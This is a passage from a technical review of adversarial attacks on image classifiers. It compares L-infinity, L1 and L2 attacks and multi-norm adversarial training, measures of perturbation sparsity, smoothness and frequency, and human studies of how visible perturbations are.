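No other way of combining the features can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, which a classifier would get by always answering +1. Suppose one attack reverses the weak features of an example of class +1, and the other flips the strong feature of an example of class −1. In both cases the strong feature mostly points to +1 and the weak ones to −1, and the two altered examples follow exactly the same distribution. A classifier can't tell them apart, so any accuracy it gains on one it loses on the other, and its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%.

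Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that the conflict is inevitable for real images, which aren't built this way. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that it is much milder there. A network trained against both norms had 65.7% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 62.5% under L1 attacks, which is 5.3 and 3.7 points lower than the accuracy of networks trained against each norm alone.

They also tested an attacker who spends a share $\lambda$ of the L-infinity budget and the rest of the L1 budget on the same image. For a linear loss with gradient $g$, the gain is at most

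$$\lambda\,\varepsilon_\infty\|g\|_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon_1\|g\|_\infty,$$

a weighted average of the gains from the two separate attacks, so mixing them never beats the better one. On the CIFAR-10 network, mixing reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, close to what the linear argument predicts.

### What training for several norms costs

The most direct approach is to attack each training image under every norm. The network then trains either on all the resulting examples (the average strategy) or only on the one with the highest loss (the max strategy). Both strategies multiply the computation needed for attacks by the number of norms. The training method in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) instead draws one norm at random for each batch, so it runs only one attack per batch.

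Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine the norms within a single attack, which they call multi steepest descent (MSD). At every step, MSD computes one gradient, tries the best L-infinity, L2 and L1 step from the current point, and keeps whichever gives the highest loss. Their results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | No attack | L-infinity, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
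|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3% | **50.7%** | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | **90.2%** | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max strategy | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average strategy | 84.6% | 42.5% | **65.0%** | **54.0%** | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | **47.0%** |

Compared with training for L-infinity alone, MSD loses only 2.7 points of accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 2.2 points on unperturbed images, and it gains 37 points under L1 attacks. The loss under L-infinity attacks is much larger on MNIST, where the thresholding trick is no longer enough. MSD's accuracy under those attacks is 62.7%, compared with 90.3% for the model trained for L-infinity alone, and its accuracy against the union of the three attacks is 58.4%. The max strategy does better than the average strategy on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10, so neither is a safe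 default.

L1 training is also sensitive to how the attack chooses its steps. The best L1 step changes a single coordinate, which makes plain PGD very slow, so Tramèr and Boneh and Maini and colleagues all change several coordinates at once. Tramèr and Boneh found that always changing the same share of coordinates led to overfitting, so they drew the share at random during training. Their L1 network kept 66.2% accuracy under L1 attacks. Maini and colleagues report only 7.9% for their L1 network at a somewhat larger budget, with most of the failures coming from attacks that do not use gradients.

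Later methods have improved union accuracy only modestly on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) routes each image through a mixture of specialised subnetworks and reaches 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reaches 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for MSD.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) starts with a CIFAR-10 network already robust to L-infinity attacks and measures how training it against each of 21 attacks affects its robustness to the others. Training against norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which alter an image in ways other than small pixel changes, but training against most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-limited ones. The effects summed to a net loss.

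### What a fair comparison needs

In the four-coordinate example, each shape of perturbation did the most damage under a different norm. A comparison of real attacks also has to hold something equal, which can be the success rate, a norm, or a score of how different the images look to people.

When attacks succeed equally often, the one with the smallest perturbations in a given norm is the best in that norm. In Chen and colleagues' table, all three attacks succeed on every image, and a different one has the smallest perturbations in each column. When success rates differ, averages over successful examples are misleading. In the same ImageNet experiment, a one-step L1 attack had a mean L2 norm of 0.187, well below the 0.705 of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it succeeded on only 1% of the attempts, presumably the easiest. Counting each failure as an infinitely large perturbation and reporting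 the median would avoid this problem.

Alternatively, one can give the attacks the same budget and compare their success rates. The result then depends on which norm sets the budget, as in Sharma and Chen's experiments. In their targeted test, EAD and PGD had similar L2 norms (7.7 and 8.9), and EAD's success rate was 30 percentage points higher. In the untargeted test, EAD at confidence 10 and PGD both had a mean L-infinity norm of 0.8, but PGD succeeded on 99.9% of the images and EAD on 39.9%. Sharma and Chen use the untargeted result to argue that EAD's images look cleaner at the same L-infinity norm. They do, but EAD failed on most of the digits that PGD changed successfully.

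Which defence performs best also depends on the attack norm. In Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, L-infinity training does best against L-infinity attacks, the average strategy does best against L2 and L1 attacks, and MSD does best against the union of all three.

Researchers choose the budget for each norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so changing each by 0.03, as the L-infinity budget allows, gives an L1 norm of about 92, far above the L1 budget of 12. That L1 budget allows 12 coordinates to cross their full range, which the L-infinity budget forbids, so neither set of perturbations contains the other. A network's lower accuracy under the L1 attack could therefore simply reflect a generous L1 budget. However, Tramèr and Boneh's L1-trained network kept 66.2% accuracy at the L1 budget that left the L-infinity-trained network with 16.4%, so the budget was not impossibly large.

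Union accuracy depends on these choices too, because it can't exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack. *S2O* (2026) tests its defence at two sets of budgets. The L1 budget is 12 in both, while the L-infinity budget rises from 2/255 to 8/255 and the L2 budget from 0.5 to 1.5. These are different tasks, so union accuracies from the two settings should not be ranked together.

The third option is to match attacks on a perceptual score such as LPIPS, a learned image distance that uses a neural network's features to approximate human judgement. Carlini and Wagner, Chen and colleagues, and Sharma and Chen all judged visibility by looking at examples. A controlled test would run each attack at many budgets, score every image and compare success rates at the same score. The ranking would be reliable only to the extent that the score matches what people see.

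## Measurements of the perturbation patterns

If the loss is linear, an attacker does best by changing every coordinate when the largest change is limited, and by making a few large changes when the total change is limited. Real networks don't have a linear loss, so researchers have measured how evenly the perturbations from attacks on them spread over the image, how smoothly they vary from pixel to pixel and which frequencies they contain. The norm strongly influences the spread. The model, its training data and the attack algorithm also affect the spread, and they largely determine the pattern the changes form.

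### What FGSM and PGD perturbations look like

Each entry of an FGSM perturbation is $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, except where the gradient is exactly zero or where clipping to the valid pixel range reduces the change. Clipping has little effect on most photographs but a large effect on handwritten digits, because many of their pixels are already black and can't be darkened. If 80% of a digit's pixels are black and FGSM would darken half of those, clipping leaves 40% of the image unchanged.

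FGSM raises or lowers each of a colour pixel's three values by the same amount, so an unclipped pixel changes in one of eight ways. When researchers magnify the perturbation, it appears as a speckle of eight colours. Because the sign step discards the gradient's magnitudes, background pixels change by as much as those in the main subject, and the picture doesn't show which pixels affect the model most.

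PGD perturbations can also contain intermediate values. PGD produced few of them on the robust networks that Wong and colleagues tested and many on the overfitted ones.

### Measuring concentration

The L0 norm counts a change of 0.0001 and a change of 1 equally, so it is a poor guide to how concentrated a perturbation is. Effective support takes the sizes into account:

$$S_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}.$$

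If $k$ coordinates change by the same amount and the rest stay put, $S_{\text{eff}}$ is $k$. The Hoyer measure uses the same ratio but runs from 0, when all changes are equal in size, to 1, when only one coordinate changes:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|\delta\|_1/\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

For images of one size, a perturbation with a larger effective support always has a smaller Hoyer value. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, requires sorting the absolute changes so that $a_1 \le a_2 \le \dots \le a_n$:

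$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{a_k}{\|\delta\|_1} \cdot \frac{n - k + \frac{1}{2}}{n}.$$

It is 0 when all changes are equal and $1 - 1/n$ when only one coordinate changes. The table shows the three measures for each of the three perturbation shapes from the four-coordinate example.

| Perturbation | Effective support | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
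| (0.1, −0.05, 0.025, −0.0125) | 2.65 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Doubling a perturbation changes none of these values, so they describe its shape and not its size.

The effective support of a gradient, divided by $n$, is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector. For normally distributed gradient entries the cosine is about 0.80, so a gradient step has an effective support of about 64% of the coordinates. FGSM without clipping has 100%, and a full FGSM step from a random start, which leaves half of the coordinates short of the limit, has 84%. A single L2 step is therefore also dense by this measure, and only an L1 or L0 limit strongly favors sparse perturbations.

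### Measuring smoothness

None of these measures depends on where the changes are. For example, a row of eight grey pixels could be perturbed with the signs + + + + − − − − or + − + − + − + −. Both perturbations change every pixel by $\varepsilon$, so they have the same value under every norm and every measure above. But replacing each of the six inner pixels by the average of itself and its two neighbours changes only two pixels in the first row, by $\frac{2}{3}\varepsilon$ each, and all six in the alternating row, by $\frac{4}{3}\varepsilon$ each.

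Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, turn this idea into a measure. They blur the perturbation at a range of strengths $\alpha$ and record how much it changes, with less weight on strong blurs:

$$T(\delta) = -\int_0^\infty e^{-\alpha}\,|C_\alpha(\delta) - \delta|\,d\alpha,$$

where $C_\alpha$ is the blur. The minus sign makes smoother perturbations score higher. They use two kinds of blur, one that averages neighbouring pixels and one that removes high frequencies. A further measure predicts each pixel from the values and slopes of its neighbours and takes the L2 norm of the errors, again with a minus sign.

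Unlike the sparsity measures, these three depend on the perturbation's magnitude. Halving a perturbation halves the effect of any blur on it, so it counts as smoother even though its pattern is the same.

### Norms between L1 and L2

Duhme and colleagues varied $p$ from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They attacked five convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and four transformers, which divide the image into patches and combine information from all of them. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets, which included photographs of flowers and German traffic signs. They chose a separate budget for each model, dataset and $p$ so that every attack reduced accuracy to one third of its normal value, and differences in the perturbations would not come from differences in how well the attacks succeeded.

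The perturbations became smoother as $p$ rose to about 1.4 and then levelled off. The Gini and Hoyer measures fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. To find the best compromise, the researchers rescaled each of the five measures to run from 0 to 1 and found the $p$ that maximized the lowest of them. The best values were mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. They clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks and were higher and more varied for most transformers.

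The experiments did not test any $p$ above 2, so they do not show how smooth L-infinity perturbations are. The best value of $p$ also depends on the range tested, because of the rescaling. Including FGSM perturbations, which have a Gini index near zero, would have stretched the sparsity scale and possibly changed the best $p$. Part of the rise in smoothness may also come from perturbation size, because attacks near $p = 1$ usually need a larger L2 norm than L2 attacks to do the same damage, and the smoothness measures penalise larger perturbations.

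The results near $p = 1$ are harder to interpret. In the linear theory, lowering $p$ always concentrates the change, but both sparsity measures peaked around $p = 1.3$, and for adversarially trained models this peak was the overall maximum. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change of algorithm. At $p = 1$ they used L1-APGD, a version of Auto-PGD designed for the L1 norm and the valid pixel range. From $p = 1.01$ they used a Frank–Wolfe method, which at each step solves the linear problem for the chosen norm and moves part of the way towards the solution. The change could explain a jump between 1 and 1.01, but not why sparsity fell as $p$ decreased from 1.3 to 1.01, where the algorithm stayed the same.

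They also contradict themselves about which of the two algorithms produces sparser perturbations. They say in one passage that L1-APGD's perturbations were noticeably less sparse than those of the Frank–Wolfe method at 1.01, and in another that the same graph shows the opposite. When they counted changed pixels separately, L1-APGD changed more on most models. Whichever reading of the graph is right, two algorithms with almost the same norm produced clearly different perturbations.

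The number of changed pixels also depended on the model. Near $p = 1$, attacks on the ViT models changed a large share of all pixels. After adversarial training with values of $p$ drawn from 1 to 2, attacks on these models changed almost the whole image. Duhme and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects especially well against sparse attacks. However, a count of changed pixels includes very small changes, so it exaggerates how evenly these perturbations spread.

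### L1 attacks without large changes

An L1 budget allows large changes to single coordinates but does not require them. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested how much the attacks depend on them by adding a cap $c$ to the budget $B$:

$$\|\delta\|_1 \le B, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

They set $B$ to 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and lowered the cap in stages from 64/255 to 2/255. They ran L1-APGD, SLIDE (which uses only the steepest 1% of coordinates at each step) and FMN (a minimum-norm attack) on six normally trained networks, for a total of 18 settings. For each setting they reported the lowest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of the successes it had without a cap.

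That cap was at most 32/255, and in two settings it was 2/255. At these caps, the median attack kept 97% of its successes, while the largest change fell by 80% and the effective support nearly tripled. The 97% is less informative than how small the caps were, because the selection rule guarantees at least 95%.

On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, L1-APGD succeeded on 89% of images without a cap on the change to each pixel value and on 85% with a cap of 4/255. The capped perturbations satisfy the usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet, and their total change is at most 20. An unclipped FGSM perturbation with the same L-infinity budget has a total change of about 2,361. FGSM perturbations are therefore much denser than the L-infinity limit requires or than an attack usually needs to succeed.

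Capped perturbations might seem less concentrated only because they use less of the L1 budget. To rule this out, the researchers reran the attack without a cap on each image where the capped attack had succeeded, using the L1 norm of the capped perturbation as the new budget. The table gives the medians.

| Images and attack | Largest change, uncapped | Largest change, capped | Effective support, uncapped | Effective support, capped |
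|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1-APGD | 0.306 | 0.063 | 37 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 0.285 | 0.125 | 38 | 55 |
| ImageNet, L1-APGD | 0.457 | 0.016 | 215 | 1,770 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 0.154 | 0.031 | 502 | 981 |

The uncapped attacks succeeded on at least 97% of these images, to the nearest percent. So most images have at least two successful perturbations with the same L1 norm but very different shapes, and the one an attacker finds depends on the search. Even the widest spread in the table, 1,770 coordinates, is only 1.2% of an ImageNet picture.

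#### Perceptual distance

On ResNet-50, the capped perturbations also had lower LPIPS distances from the original image. The median fell by 68% for L1-APGD (from 0.0155 to 0.0049), 38% for FMN and 26% for SLIDE. DISTS, another learned image distance, also fell, and both results held when the comparison included only images on which the attack succeeded with and without the cap. The choice of attack mattered as much as the cap, since FMN without a cap had a median LPIPS of 0.0041, lower than L1-APGD with one. FMN is a minimum-norm attack, so it often uses less than the full perturbation budget. Tests with observers are needed to determine whether people notice the difference.

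#### Clipping after the attack

Clipping the result of an ordinary L1 attack is a simpler way to remove large changes, but it works badly. With a cap of 16/255 on a CIFAR-10 network, L1-APGD succeeded 47% of the time after clipping and FMN 4%. Enforcing the same cap during the attack raised these rates by 45 and 88 percentage points. Clipping afterwards removes part of the perturbation, and the attack can't use the freed budget elsewhere. FMN probably loses more because its perturbations only just cross the decision boundary, so almost any reduction moves the image back across it.

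In some settings the cap increased success. On the ViT-B/16 transformer, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed many perturbations that would have worked. On ResNet-50, running L1-APGD five times instead of once reduced the advantage of a 64/255 cap from 4 percentage points to 2. Some of the concentration in L1 perturbations may therefore come from how the attack searches.

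#### Adversarially trained networks

Results on four adversarially trained networks were mixed. On a network trained against L1 attacks, L1-APGD kept 97% of its successes under a cap of 32/255. On a network trained with MSD against three norms, L1-APGD and SLIDE met the 95% standard only under the loosest cap, 64/255. On two networks trained against L-infinity attacks, L1-APGD fell short of that standard under every cap, but SLIDE met it with caps of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

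The last figure is based on only 44 images, the 6% of 731 on which SLIDE fooled the ImageNet network. If SLIDE had fooled the network on three fewer, the cap would not have qualified.

### Where an attack spends its budget

Attacks with the same L1 budget can also change different parts of a picture. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) gave attackers a budget that allowed an average change of 4/255 per coordinate, with caps of about 12/255. For a 224 × 224 image, this budget totals 2,361, more than 100 times the budget of 20 in the other experiments with caps. They then tried to steer the attack towards the pixels that matter most to the model.

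Their method first computes the gradient of the true class's logit at the original image and averages its absolute value over the three colours of each pixel. After some trimming and rescaling, this gives an importance $M_i$ for every coordinate, with a mean of 1. The attack then maximises the ordinary loss plus a reward

$$\frac{\lambda}{nb}\sum_i (M_i - 1)\,|\delta_i|,$$

where $b$ is the average change allowed and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. (In practice they use a smooth approximation to $|\delta_i|$.) Changing an important pixel earns a reward and changing an unimportant one carries a penalty, but the set of permitted perturbations stays the same.

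On ten robust networks, the guided attack's success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best of three standard attacks under the same limits. The average success rate rose from 13.4% to 20.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.6% to 44.5% on ImageNet. The standard attacks put about 11% of their total change into the most important 10% of pixels, hardly more than if they had ignored importance, while the guided attack put 19% to 30% there. The table compares the guided attack's perturbations with those of APGD using the cross-entropy loss.

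| Measure | CIFAR-10, APGD | CIFAR-10, guided | ImageNet, APGD | ImageNet, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective support, share of pixels | 84% | 40% | 82% | 56% |
| Gini index over pixels | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Largest change | 11.5/255 | 16.8/255 | 13.3/255 | 16.9/255 |
| LPIPS | 0.0022 | 0.0030 | 0.042 | 0.051 |

The APGD perturbations are dense even though an L1 budget limits them. Sign steps are a likely reason. With its reward switched off, Shirian and Vadaei's own attack takes sign steps that ignore the gradient's magnitudes, and it too put less than 11% of its change into the most important tenth of the pixels. An attack algorithm designed for L-infinity can therefore shape a perturbation even when a different norm sets the budget.

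Some of the improvement came from unevenness alone. When Shirian and Vadaei randomly shuffled the importance map, the attack still did better than without a map, achieving 31% to 43% of the full gain, depending on the dataset. More concentration did not always increase success. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 10.2% without the reward to 20.6% at the best setting of $\lambda$, then fell to 14.7% at the strongest setting, while the share of change in important pixels kept growing.

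A version of L1-APGD adapted to these limits succeeded on 69% of images against one ImageNet network, compared with 36% for the guided attack. It was also well ahead on the two CIFAR networks where Shirian and Vadaei compared them. The guided attack's gains are therefore evidence that standard sign-based attacks waste much of an L1 budget, but they do not show that an importance map would improve an attack already designed for that norm.

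The LPIPS changes agree with those in the cap experiments. Under the same L1 budget, spreading the perturbation more evenly lowered LPIPS and concentrating it raised LPIPS. This comparison does not apply to a fixed L-infinity budget, where a sparser perturbation also has a smaller total change.

### Frequency content

A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture, and the highest-frequency ones change from one pixel to the next. Photographs consist mainly of low frequencies, while random noise contains all frequencies about equally.

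Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, averaged the spectra of successful PGD perturbations. The average spectrum was roughly flat, like that of noise, for a normally trained network, but concentrated in the low frequencies, like that of a natural image, for an adversarially trained one. Since the attack was PGD both times, this suggests that the difference comes from the networks and how they were trained.

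The sign step does have an effect of its own on frequency. Suppose the gradient varies across an image as a slow sine wave. Its sign is then a square wave, which has the Fourier series

$$\text{sign}(\sin t) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin t + \frac{\sin 3t}{3} + \frac{\sin 5t}{5} + \dots\right).$$

The original frequency contains $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the squared L2 norm, and the other 19% is at frequencies at least three times as high. FGSM thus adds fine detail to a smooth gradient but keeps its main pattern. This added detail is not enough to flatten the spectrum, so when FGSM perturbations look like noise, the gradient itself must already contain a lot of fine detail.

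Yin and colleagues also tested the networks' sensitivity directly by adding one wave at a time, each with an L2 norm of 4, to CIFAR-10 images. The normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with added random noise both made a network much more resistant to high frequencies and slightly less resistant to the lowest ones. These results fit the spectra of the PGD perturbations, since an attacker looking for a small perturbation gains most from the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive.

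High frequencies in the training images contain information that predicts the label, which helps explain why ordinary networks respond to fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet pictures from which they had removed all but the high frequencies. The networks reached an accuracy of about 50%, although the remaining content was almost invisible to people. This result agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features.

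A spectrum does not fully describe a pattern, and two kinds of change with the same average spectrum can affect a network very differently. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise that had the same average spectrum as artificial fog. Its accuracy on the most heavily fogged images was 46%, compared with 74% for a network without this training. They also warn that the statistics of adversarial perturbations depend on how the attacker makes them. An attacker can search only among low frequencies, which is one reason filters that remove fine detail are unreliable defences.

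Later work measures the gradient instead of finished perturbations. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) takes the Fourier transform of a model's input gradient and finds that the frequencies the model is most sensitive to depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. This measure describes a single L2 step exactly, because that step is proportional to the gradient. An FGSM step has the same main pattern, plus the detail added by taking the sign of each gradient component.

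### Gradients that resemble objects

Yin and colleagues cite a finding by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues that adversarially trained models also have "semantically meaningful gradients", which people can relate to the content of the picture, and suggest that the shift to low frequencies may be the reason. Researchers who generate images to show what a network has learned often restrict the search to low frequencies because this produces more recognisable pictures, and adversarial training may have a similar effect on gradients. This is a conjecture, and low frequencies can't be the whole explanation, since a smooth blur need not resemble anything.

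The norm used in training could also contribute. FGSM training effectively adds an L1 penalty on the gradient, which tends to push small entries to zero. If the background of a picture matters little to the label, its gradient entries would be among the first to shrink, so the object would stand out. Training on L2 examples would have a similar but weaker effect.

FGSM can hide a recognisable pattern in the gradient because it uses only the sign of each component. If the gradient is large on a dog and tiny but not zero on the grass behind it, an L2 step keeps the dog's outline. The FGSM step loses the outline unless the signs also follow it. An FGSM perturbation can therefore look like noise even when people could recognise the object in the gradient.

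### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that fools a model when an attacker adds it to many images. In a linear model with two classes, FGSM produces one for each class, because the gradient has the same signs for every image of that class. When the classes are handwritten 3s and 7s, the attack adds one pattern to all the 3s and its negative to all the 7s, before any clipping.

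In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, and the attacker has to look for what the gradients have in common. Let $g^{(1)}, \dots, g^{(m)}$ be the gradients for $m$ images and $\bar{g}$ their average. To first order, the perturbation that raises the average loss most within an L-infinity budget, and the rise it achieves, are

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\bar{g}), \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g^{(j)} \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\|\bar{g}\|_1.$$

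If the gradients for different images were unrelated, they would mostly cancel, and the entries of the mean gradient $\bar{g}$ would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of images. With 10,000 images, they would be about 1% of the size of a single image's gradient entries, and a universal perturbation would have almost no effect at a small budget. Under an L2 limit, the best universal perturbation is $\varepsilon\bar{g}/\|\bar{g}\|_2$, and its effect would shrink in the same way. The norm determines the shape of the best universal perturbation, but the perturbation works only if the model has the same weakness on many images.

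The single waves that Yin and colleagues added to images are evidence of such a weakness, because the waves do not depend on the picture. Certain waves with an L2 norm of 24 reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to below 10%, although people could still tell what the pictures showed. A change of 8/255 to every coordinate has about half that norm. An attacker who can try several waves on the model needs a norm of only 15.7 to bring accuracy below 30%, without using gradients or knowing anything about the individual image. Networks trained on images with random noise were more resistant to the high-frequency waves, so training can remove at least part of the shared weakness.

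## Studies of what people can see

Experiments with people show that the visibility of a perturbation depends on how much each pixel changes, how many pixels change, where they are, what pattern they form and what the picture contains, so no single norm predicts it. Researchers often describe FGSM perturbations as imperceptible because no pixel value changes by much, and the usual budget of 8/255 is easy to overlook in many photographs. But in one experiment where people could compare the altered image with the original, they typically noticed an FGSM perturbation at about half that size.

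### The case for limiting the largest change

Goodfellow and colleagues based their choice of norm on the precision of sensors and image files. An 8-bit file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. They argued that a sensible classifier should therefore give the same answer if every coordinate changes by less than this.

This reasoning leads specifically to the L-infinity norm, because saving an image rounds each coordinate separately. If the original values already lie on the 256 levels, rounding removes any change of less than half a level per coordinate. For a 224 × 224 colour image, such a change can have an L2 norm of up to 0.76. But an L2 limit of 0.76 would also allow the attacker to move a single coordinate by 194 levels, which rounding would not remove.

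The precision of image files is a reason to use the L-infinity norm for very small changes, but most budgets in use are far too large for this argument. A budget of 8/255 lets each coordinate take any of 17 levels, and the file preserves them all. Even the panda perturbation, which moved each value by one level, survives saving. File precision therefore does not show that people or classifiers should ignore a change of eight levels.

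In a book chapter, *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016) argued that the limit on a perturbation's size should stop the attacker from changing what the picture shows, and that the L-infinity norm does this better than the L2 norm. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2019) illustrate the problem with the L2 norm using three perturbations of a handwritten digit, each with an L2 norm of 3.96. One turns the digit into a different digit, one is random noise that leaves it readable, and one produces an image that belongs to no class.

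An L2 norm of 3.96 is equivalent to changing about 16 pixels from black to white, which is enough to add or erase a stroke. According to the slides, researchers typically use a norm of 7, which is the norm of an FGSM perturbation that changes all 784 pixels by 0.25, so an L2 limit of 7 would let an attacker change the image's true class. An L-infinity limit of 0.25 allows noise with the same L2 norm but prevents the attacker from fully drawing or erasing a stroke. Goodfellow (2018) therefore treats the limit as a way to carry a label over to nearby images rather than as a model of human perception.

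Tanay and Griffin object that how large a perturbation looks to people depends on how many pixels change as well as on the largest change. They therefore prefer the L2 norm, although they consider the choice a technicality that matters little in practice, except that it determines the direction of the attack.

### Studies with small images

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran online studies with 299 participants to test whether images that are close under a norm also look alike. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, with norms and limits from earlier papers. Participants saw some altered images as different from the originals even though the changes were well within those limits.

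A small norm is therefore not sufficient for two images to look alike, and earlier work had already shown that it isn't necessary. For example, moving a picture one pixel to the left is almost impossible to see, but wherever a black area meets a white one, some pixel values change by their full range. The shifted image therefore has the largest possible L-infinity distance from the original.

The participants sorted these thumbnails into categories, which makes the results hard to apply to photographs. People usually notice a change to a normal-sized photograph well before the change is large enough to make them call its subject something else. A study of visibility therefore needs to measure the smallest change that people notice.

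### Finding the smallest visible change

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured how strong a perturbation must be for people to just notice it in photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels. Participants started with the original and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the perturbation one step at a time. They could go back as far as the original, and they submitted the image when the change became just noticeable.

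The study applied ten kinds of perturbation to each photograph. Eight were artificial patterns that moved selected values towards mid-grey by the same amount. These patterns ranged from a single red value to the whole image, and included scattered dots, rectangles and changes around the animal's eyes. The other two were FGSM and PGD perturbations computed on Inception v3 and scaled up or down.

The researchers recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They added four trials in which the image suddenly became very noisy at step 20, and kept only the 42 people who responded between steps 18 and 22 in all four.

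The table converts five of the median results for the panda to norms on the 0 to 1 scale. The L3 norm is the p-norm with $p = 3$. If a norm matched what people see, its column would have the same value in every row.

| Change to the panda | Noticed at (8-bit levels) | L1 | L2 | L3 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 scattered red values | 57.5 | 65 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.23 |
| All three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 31 | 35 | 2.1 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
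| Central square, 101 × 101 pixels | 6 | 720 | 4.1 | 0.74 | 0.024 |
| Whole image towards mid-grey | 9.5 | 9,992 | 19.3 | 2.4 | 0.037 |
| FGSM | about 4 | 4,190 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 0.016 |

In the L1 column, the largest value is 285 times the smallest. The ratio is about 14 for L-infinity, 9 for L2 and 3 for L3. Sen and colleagues, who used a different measure of spread and the data for all ten patterns, also found that the L3 norm was the best approximation. They do not recommend it as a model of human vision, because considerable variation remained.

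Their main result rules out every p-norm as a measure of what people notice. In the cat image, they compared changes to 288 red values around the eyes with equal changes to 288 red values scattered at random. Any p-norm depends only on how many values change and by how much, so it predicts the same threshold for both. The median participant noticed the change around the eyes at 37 levels and the scattered change at 62. A statistical test gave a probability of about 1 in 100,000 for a difference this large if the thresholds had the same distribution.

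The patterns in the first two rows of the table both change 288 values, but people noticed the changes much sooner when they fell on all three colours of the same pixels.

In the panda image, people noticed a change to the central square at 6 levels but needed 9.5 levels to notice a change to the whole image, which includes the square. No norm could predict this reversal. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal. Changing more pixels by the same amount can thus make a change harder to see if it removes a visible boundary.

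#### How visible was FGSM?

The median L1 norm for FGSM on the panda corresponds to a change of about 4 levels in nearly every coordinate, or a budget of roughly 4/255. On the macaw, people noticed PGD at a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels per coordinate, but noticed a shift of the whole image towards mid-grey only at 8.5 levels. Both perturbations covered the image, so the difference must come from their patterns. Fine noise alters the contrast between neighbouring pixels much more than a shift towards grey does.

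At these thresholds, most participants would have seen an 8/255 perturbation. However, detection was easier than usual because participants knew that the picture was changing, watched it change and could return to the original. Someone who sees only the finished image would probably need a larger change to notice it, particularly if they weren't looking for one. The experiment also covered only three photographs, and participants used their own screens.

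Before running the experiment, the researchers surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception. The rest gave no justification.

### Ratings and choices

A threshold marks the point at which people first notice a perturbation, but doesn't measure how objectionable they find larger ones. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate how faithful adversarial images from several attacks were to their originals. They considered the norms unsuitable because norms correlate poorly with human judgement, so they used the ratings to test fifteen existing measures of image fidelity as substitutes.

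People can also guide the attack directly. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used an evolutionary search, which generates a small set of altered images and builds the next set from the best ones. Such a search normally ranks the images with a norm, but here a person picked the ones that looked closest to the original. The search uses only the model's labels and the person's choices, so it needs no gradients or numerical distance.

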